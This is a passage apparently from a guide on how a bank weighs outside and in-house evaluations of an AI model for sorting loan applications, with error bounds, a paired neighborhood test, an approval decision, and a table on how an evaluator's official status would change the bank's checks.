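| Outside evaluation | Version 3.1: 0 serious errors in 1,000 cases from 40 templates. Upper bound 0.30 percent if the cases are independent, about 1 percent if their correlation is 0.1 |
| Weaknesses | Older version; vendor paid; English-language cases from large cities; no access to error logs or internal workings; no reliance letter |
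| Other documents | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and vendor's insurance policy; neither counted as evidence of accuracy |
| Bank's own test | 2 serious errors in 1,000 past applications. Upper bound 0.63 percent, about 1,260 a year |
| Recent immigrants | 0 serious errors in 300 additional applications. Upper bound 1.0 percent, about 100 a year |
| Paired test | 500 applications run twice with only the neighborhood changed; 3 changed queue, with no clear pattern |
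| Decision | Approved for 20,000 applications over three months, with weekly checks of all three queues |
| Review early if | The version or prompt changes, the 300-case check finds a new serious error, or complaints rise |
| Responsible | Head of consumer lending, with name, signature and date |

The bank's own test produced a worse result than the evaluator's, but it is better evidence because it used the bank's applicants and prompt and the current version of the model. Whether 1,260 possible errors are acceptable depends partly on how many errors loan officers make now. If they sort 1 percent of applications wrongly, they make 2,000 errors a year. The officers who review refusals will also catch some of the model's mistakes. But nobody routinely reviews the loans it fast-tracks, so the weekly checks should concentrate on those.

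### What official status would change

The table shows how the bank's work would change if the evaluator had one of three kinds of status and that status covered this evaluation.

| Step | Registered in California | Accredited as a testing laboratory | Licensed accountant working under the SSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the bounds | Same | Same | Same |
| Check the version, prompt and applicants | Same | Same | Same |
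| Check the evaluator's competence | Nearly the same, because the state does not test it first | Much less work | Less work on auditing skills, the same on AI |
| Check whether the model had seen the tests | Same | Perhaps less work, if the accredited method covers this | Same |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Less work, though the vendor may still pay | Less work, though the vendor may still pay | Less work, though the vendor may still pay |
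| Find out what access the vendor refused | Less work, because the report must describe material gaps | Same | Less work, because serious gaps affect the opinion |
| Ask for permission to rely on the report | Same | Same | Same |

California's AB 1405 probably would not cover this report even after registration becomes compulsory in 2029, because the evaluator tested how accurately the model sorts loans, not the vendor's controls for complying with state law.

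If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a license under it would help the bank even less, because being licensed to assess catastrophic risk would not show that a verifier could recognize a badly sorted loan application.
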